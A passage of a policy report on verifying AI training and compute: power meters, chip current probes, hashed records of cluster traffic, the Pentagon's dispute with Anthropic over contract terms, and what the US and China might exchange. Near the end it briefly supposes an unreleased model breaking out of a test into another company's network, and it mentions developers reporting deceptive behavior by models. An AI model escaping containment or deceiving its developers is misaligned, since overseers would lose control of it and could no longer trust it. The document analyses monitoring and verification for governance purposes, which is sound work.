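The method also can't measure the size of a training run. It would suit a promise that a particular site only serves customers, since any large training run there would break the promise. At a site where the developer is allowed to train models, the meter would detect training on most days, and inspectors would need other evidence that no run had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If the invented developer declared 60,000 of its chips for training and 40,000 for inference, these meters would mainly help inspectors check the 40,000 inference chips.

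### Measuring the current of a single chip

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran tests on real hardware, but on only one AI chip. A probe clamped around one of the chip's power cables measured the current about 200,000 times a second, for 23.4 hours in total. During that time the chip trained a small model, ran it to answer requests, did other computing or sat idle.

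Kimpson's program learned only from recordings of the permitted work, inference and idling, and flagged any five-second stretch that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a separate test on a later day, the program monitored the current continuously and caught all 188 hidden episodes of training that counted toward the result, typically within three seconds. An inspector using this method would not have to guess in advance how an operator might cheat.

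However, the disguises did not adapt to the detector, and the 99.9% figure comes from data that Kimpson also used while developing the method. The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was active for only half an hour of that time. For inference alone, the results are consistent with as many as six false alarms an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would be unmanageable at scale, because 100,000 chips with a probe each would set off more than 11,000 alarms an hour. Inspectors would need a way to combine the signals or would need to monitor a changing sample of chips.

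The program's accuracy depends on its recordings of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. Inspectors must witness the work, since a bad recording can leave the program unable to detect undeclared work without setting off any alarm. They also have to record on several days, because when Kimpson used recordings from a single day, the program flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. The program flags anything undeclared, so a developer would need another visit before offering a new kind of service.

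### Recording the traffic in and out

A data center that secretly trains a model is of limited use if the results can't leave it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would record everything entering and leaving a cluster without showing the contents to the inspectors.

The device would sit on each data link to the outside world and compute a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short string of characters that identifies the data. Anyone with the original data can recompute the hash, but nobody can recover the data from it. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the developer would keep the data. Later the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility. Computers there would rerun the declared work and check that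 it gave the same output. If the developer had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

Optical splitters would give the inspectors and the developer each a copy of the relevant signals, so neither would have to trust a chip made by the other. The inspectors could check that the hashes were genuine, and the developer could check that nothing else was leaving with them. This handles the trade-off between verification and secrecy better than a meter that only one side understands.

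Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Their design works only if data has no other way out of the building, which someone would have to verify by physical inspection. They estimate that some data could still get past the device unnoticed, and that in the worst case a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Preventing most of this leakage would require AI outputs that computers can reproduce exactly, which some developers have recently come close to achieving.

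### Access to the site

| Method | Evidence so far | Access the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Simulated data centers | The power supply of each building or rack, with seals against tampering |
| Current probe | One chip, 23.4 hours | The inside of the servers, and several witnessed recordings of permitted work |
| Traffic record | A design | Every outside data link, physical checks for other exits, and a secure facility for rerunning work |

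The power meter is the easiest to write into a contract, because its installers could stay out of the server rooms if it went on a building's main supply. An invented clause might read:

> The Developer will let the Verifier install, own and test power meters at every site where the Developer or an affiliate uses more than 5,000 AI chips. The meters will take at least four readings a second, and the readings will stay at the site. The Verifier will report only whether the readings match the declared use, and may visit within 48 hours of an alarm. If the chips are rented, the Developer will obtain the site owner's consent.

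The meter's readings stay at the site because they would show a rival when the developer trains and how long each training step takes. The right to visit matters as much as the meter, because an alarm can only show that something needs explaining.

The contract would also have to name the verifier. Beijing would not trust Pentagon-owned meters, and Washington would not let a Chinese agency install equipment on the power supply of an American data center. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reveals only whether a state is complying, but both sides would remember that the CIA used the inspections in Iraq to spy. The IAEA has decades of practice with sealed instruments at nuclear sites. No comparable body exists for AI, so the Pentagon could write the clause now but could not yet name the verifier.

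## Would companies and governments agree to such terms?

Companies would probably accept the less burdensome terms, such as notice of large training runs, if their competitors had to accept them too. Defense contracts pay too little to persuade them to accept the more burdensome ones. The Pentagon has good reasons to want the reports for itself but few to share them with Beijing. The US and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has publicly promised to share any figures on chips or training runs.

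### What a defense contract is worth to a developer

Each of the July 2025 awards had a ceiling of $200 million, of which the department initially committed about $2 million. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment at a valuation of $730 billion on February 27, the day it reached its deal for classified networks. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, November 19, so the ceiling is about 0.01% of that. The shares closed 17% above their offer price, which added about $250 billion to the company's value, more than a thousand times the ceiling.

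Anthropic's agreement was for two years, so it could have brought in at most $100 million a year on average. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, an assumed figure that is probably low for the leading companies, takes in that much in less than two days.

At these prices, the department can't pay for terms that slow a developer down. If government evaluators delayed the internal use of each new model by two weeks, and the delays cost the company 1% of a year's revenue, it would lose $200 million. The whole ceiling would cover one year's losses and leave nothing for the work itself. A training notice would cost almost nothing to prepare, and a company would mainly worry about leaks. The agreements of May 2026 may be worth more, but the department has not published what it will pay under them.

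Developers have other reasons to want military business. Their engineers with security clearances see problems that no commercial customer would show them. A Pentagon agreement can also help a company sell to the rest of the government. In August 2025, a month after its Pentagon award, Anthropic announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Defense contractors also build the models into their own products, which brings in more sales.

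A contract also may not protect a supplier from hostile treatment. The department excluded Anthropic even though the company was the first developer with frontier models on classified networks and had a Top Secret facility clearance.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to drop all its limits on use and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful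 use" language into every AI contract within 180 days.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with anyone affiliated with the department. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defense needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. As the court pointed out, he was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

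By then the two sides were not far apart on the wording. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the department had offered terms that included some of Anthropic's own language on surveillance and autonomy. But Anthropic thought the department could still set those limits aside whenever it considered that necessary.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours.

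The department then issued designations under two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because the laws were separate.

| Law | Court | Rulings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal district court in California | Blocked the designation in March and overturned it on August 27 |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply chain law | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to pause the designation in April and upheld it on September 25 |

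In August, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. It also found that the designation broke the procurement law. But it noted that nobody disputed the department's right to choose its AI vendor.

In September, two appeals court judges found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, and a third dissented, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The ruling still stood in mid-November, so the department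 could keep Claude out of its systems.

The government's best argument is about reliability. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, says the district court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander can't plan around a tool whose maker may object to how it is used. This argument supports choosing another supplier, but it does less to explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to defense.

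### How much leverage each side had

The department could do the most damage through other companies. The district court said in its order that the original measures threatened to cripple Anthropic. The appeals court considered only the narrower designation, and in April it described the likely harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported.

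The government's lawyers had already narrowed the other designation. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for non-defense work, and could even use a general license to write software for the department's national security systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But contractors may be more cautious than the law requires. After the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

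Anthropic nevertheless went public two months later at a valuation far larger than its Pentagon award. A leading developer can evidently afford to lose the military as a customer. Whether one could survive the full ban Hegseth announced in February is less clear, because the courts blocked the broadest measures before investors had to judge them.

The company had leverage too, because the military relied on its model. *Military AI Policy by Contract*, by the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026), cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become very dependent on Claude, and that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Right after the February measures, the department was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and wrote that the two sides were "very close". In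 August it was discussing work with the company on Mythos.

This leverage did not last. By September the department had moved most of its classified AI work to other models. A developer that wants to bargain over reporting terms would do best to do so while it has the strongest model and officials have no alternative.

The department can also play the companies off against each other. Tillipman quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling employees that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would say, "We'll do whatever you want". That pressure works well when the department wants to use a model without limits, because it needs only one willing supplier.

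Competition is much less useful for collecting information about the whole industry. If seven developers agree to give notice of large training runs and an eighth refuses, the department can buy from the seven and lose little as a customer, but it can't tell a rival that no American company has a larger run under way. The eighth developer might gain business from customers who prefer a supplier with fewer obligations.

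A developer that quietly turned down a reporting clause might not be able to use Anthropic's legal defense, because the August ruling rests largely on Anthropic's public criticism of the government. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the September ruling leaves companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon might be able to force reporting terms on a reluctant developer.

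Forcing companies to accept these terms would probably make their reports worse. A company that reports deceptive behavior by an unreleased model gives officials evidence that its products are dangerous, and those officials can designate the company a supply chain risk. A sensible company would therefore report as little as the contract allowed. The contract could reduce this problem by stating that officials will not use a prompt and honest report as grounds for excluding the company.

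Companies have less to fear from terms that apply to everyone. When OpenAI announced its February deal, Altman asked the department to offer the same terms to all AI companies. He was talking about limits on military use, but the reasoning also applies to reporting, since a developer loses little to its competitors if they all disclose the same facts. The leading developers have also agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord, so they do not object to all scrutiny.

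### Are contracts the right place for such rules?

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate. The rules for military AI increasingly come from private agreements between the government and individual companies. These agreements bind only the two sides, who can change them at any time, and Congress and the public have little say in them. OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their February deal after only a few days of talks. Within days, a public backlash led OpenAI to announce new language on surveillance. Altman later acknowledged the deal had been "rushed".

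Such terms are also hard to enforce. Under ordinary procurement contracts, a company usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterward. Other transaction agreements are exempt even from that procedure, so the two sides have only the remedies they negotiated. If a model reaches the military inside another contractor's product, the developer's rights may depend on a separate commercial agreement.

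Tillipman is mainly concerned with companies that try to limit what the government does. Under a reporting clause, the government would be the one waiting for a remedy. If a developer decided that its 90-day run did not count as a single run and gave no notice, officials might win the dispute only a year after the model was finished.

Contracts are easy to change, which is also a problem for a rival. Beijing could not be confident that a clause in force in March would still exist in June, particularly if the government redacted the contract. A statute is public, and Congress has to vote to repeal it.

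The government may also lack the staff to enforce complicated terms. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are depleting the department's purchasing workforce. Congress has also shown some interest in asking contractors for less data. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, objected that a defense policy bill would reduce the disclosures the department uses to judge whether a contractor's price is fair.

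The main argument for contracts is speed. A Secretary who wanted training notices could issue an order like Hegseth's on "any lawful use", with the same 180-day deadline. Biden's order lasted 15 months without producing a final rule on quarterly reports, and reports under section 1634 of the Senate's defense bill would not arrive before the second half of 2027.

Contracts can also shape a product before anyone uses it. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments can use procurement to turn legal and policy goals into technical requirements, and so influence how companies design military AI. The article adds that this works only if companies also have good internal oversight.

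Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* agrees with Tillipman that lawmakers should settle the disputed questions. That view is most convincing for surveillance and lethal force, because a contract on those subjects affects people who had no part in it. A contractual duty to report chip numbers affects the public much less directly, so the lack of a vote in Congress matters less. The bigger drawback is that the duty would not cover developers without defense contracts, which a law could reach.

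The department could add training notices and chip declarations to its contracts now, and Congress could then use that experience to write a law for all large developers. Officials would learn which definitions companies dispute and how much the reports cost to prepare. But lawmakers might treat the contracts as a solution and do nothing further.

### Why the Pentagon might not want to share

The department buys AI to gain a military advantage. Its January strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that don't quite do what people want. A department with those priorities would welcome a reporting clause, because advance notice of new models would help it plan. It would have little reason to want a release clause, which would show China whether American developers were ahead and by how much.

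The department would also be an unreliable source, because it could use reports of fast Chinese progress to ask for a larger budget and might prefer to keep a large American lead secret. Chinese officials would consider both motives when they read an American declaration. The companies might worry about giving their most sensitive plans to an agency that negotiates prices with them and their competitors.

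A contract can name another agency to receive the reports while the Pentagon pays for them. Three departments are plausible.

| Department | Why it could hold the reports | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | It tests frontier models, and Biden's 2023 order named it to receive similar reports | It also enforces export controls, so companies may fear what it does with their chip lists |
| State | It has run a center for exchanging arms control notices with Moscow since 1988 | It has few specialists who could judge a training report |
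| Treasury | Its secretary, Scott Bessent, worked out the AI incident channel with China | It has little experience of testing AI models |

The Commerce Department seems best suited to collect the reports, as it already collects some of the nuclear declarations that the United States sends to the IAEA. China might not want to deal with Commerce, though. Three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in November, Commerce took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The State Department could handle the exchange, using information that Commerce had checked.

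Under this arrangement, the Pentagon would still see the reports it paid for and could object to a release. The contract would have to limit those objections, or the Pentagon could informally veto releases by raising security concerns each quarter.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to exchange

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably expect to learn the same things about the United States, so both sides have reason to attend but say little.

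China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington. On September 26, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

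Neither the US nor China has published a definition of an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet doesn't define one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it also unclear what kind of notice each side would give. The Helsinki Final Act was far more specific, calling for at least 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops.

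Bessent suggested in a speech on November 10 that the next talks would go further. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a syndicated report. Such an exchange would help each side understand the other's test scores if they ever shared any. But it would cover testing methods, which a government can explain without revealing any model's scores.

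A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent announced afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions no exchange of testing methods or of figures on chips and training runs. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The two leaders plan to meet again in mid-December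 at the G20 summit in Miami.

The pledge covers how armies use finished models, the subject that governments know most about from their own classified networks. The Pentagon could check its logs to see whether a human approved each strike. China has no access to those logs. The pledge also doesn't cover training, so it would not ease fears of secret development.

The incident channel covers only one item on a rival's list, and only after something has gone wrong. A warning could also reveal what the sender wants to keep secret. If a Chinese developer's unreleased model broke out of a test and got into an American company's network, a prompt alert would reveal that the model existed and what it could do, so Beijing might wait to see whether anyone noticed.

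Each government can also report only the incidents it knows about, and American officials might first learn of a laboratory accident from the news. Requiring laboratories to report incidents to their own government would make the channel more useful, even if the two countries shared nothing else.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Bessent told CNBC that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Neither remark rules out exchanging data, but both suggest that Washington would want something valuable in return.

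### What Beijing learns about Chinese developers

China would have to offer matching information, and its rules for public AI services are stricter than American federal ones. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence opinion. Officials can inspect the service and ask about the source, size and type of its training data.

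The assessment mostly covers the model's output. Under technical guidelines from 2024, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination. At least 90% of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable. A regulator could learn from these results whether a chatbot avoids forbidden topics, but not how many chips the company used to train it.

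The rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. They also require no notice before a training run and set no FLOP threshold. A developer's best unreleased model therefore need not appear in the registry, which is the same gap that the Pentagon's deployments have.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines nearly 2,900 Chinese military award notices for AI-related work from 2023 and 2024. It identifies more than 1,500 winning organizations. State-owned defense companies and research institutes led the list, but many of the suppliers were smaller private firms. A Chinese officer who buys a target-recognition system from such a firm learns about that system and perhaps about the firm, but may learn nothing about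 the developer of the model inside it.

The Chinese military can run a leading model without buying anything from its developer, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. In 2025, Reuters found about a dozen military tenders that mentioned models from DeepSeek, one of these companies. DeepSeek would owe the military no briefing or report if another firm downloaded its model and built a product around it. CSET's evidence is also incomplete, since the military does not publish its classified purchases.

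Developers sometimes tell the public more about compute than the registration rules require. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, excluding earlier research and experiments. Without any exchange, American officials could therefore learn how much computing that run took, but they could not work out the company's total.

Beijing also has powers that no public register would show. It influences which foreign chips companies buy and where they build data centers, and a 2017 law requires organizations to support state intelligence work. Beijing could probably obtain a list of every large developer's chips much faster than Washington could negotiate one. Outsiders don't know whether it already has such a list.

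China would have strong reasons not to share such a list. Bessent said the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was the most advanced one China could buy with a license. He also said Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own. An accurate count would show Washington how well its export controls work. It might also reveal chips that smugglers brought in, or computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the United States had just moved to restrict. Britain's Admiralty similarly worried between the wars about what disclosing its own stocks would reveal.

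Exchanging identical lists would therefore carry unequal risks for the two countries. The United States would disclose a strength, which might provoke China to spend more, while China would disclose a weakness that the United States is trying to make worse. Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for looser chip controls in return, but Bessent's remarks suggest they would not get them. Descriptions of how companies supervise their internal AI systems would be easier to trade, because neither side's export policy depends on them.

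Washington might also have trouble collecting the facts, because a developer could refuse to report. Beijing could order every developer to report, but American officials would suspect that it could just as easily order them to report a false number. An American executive could dispute an official declaration in court or in the press, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, while a Chinese executive would take a far greater risk by doing so. American officials would probably want meters in Chinese data centers before they trusted a Chinese list, and China would then demand the same access to American data centers.
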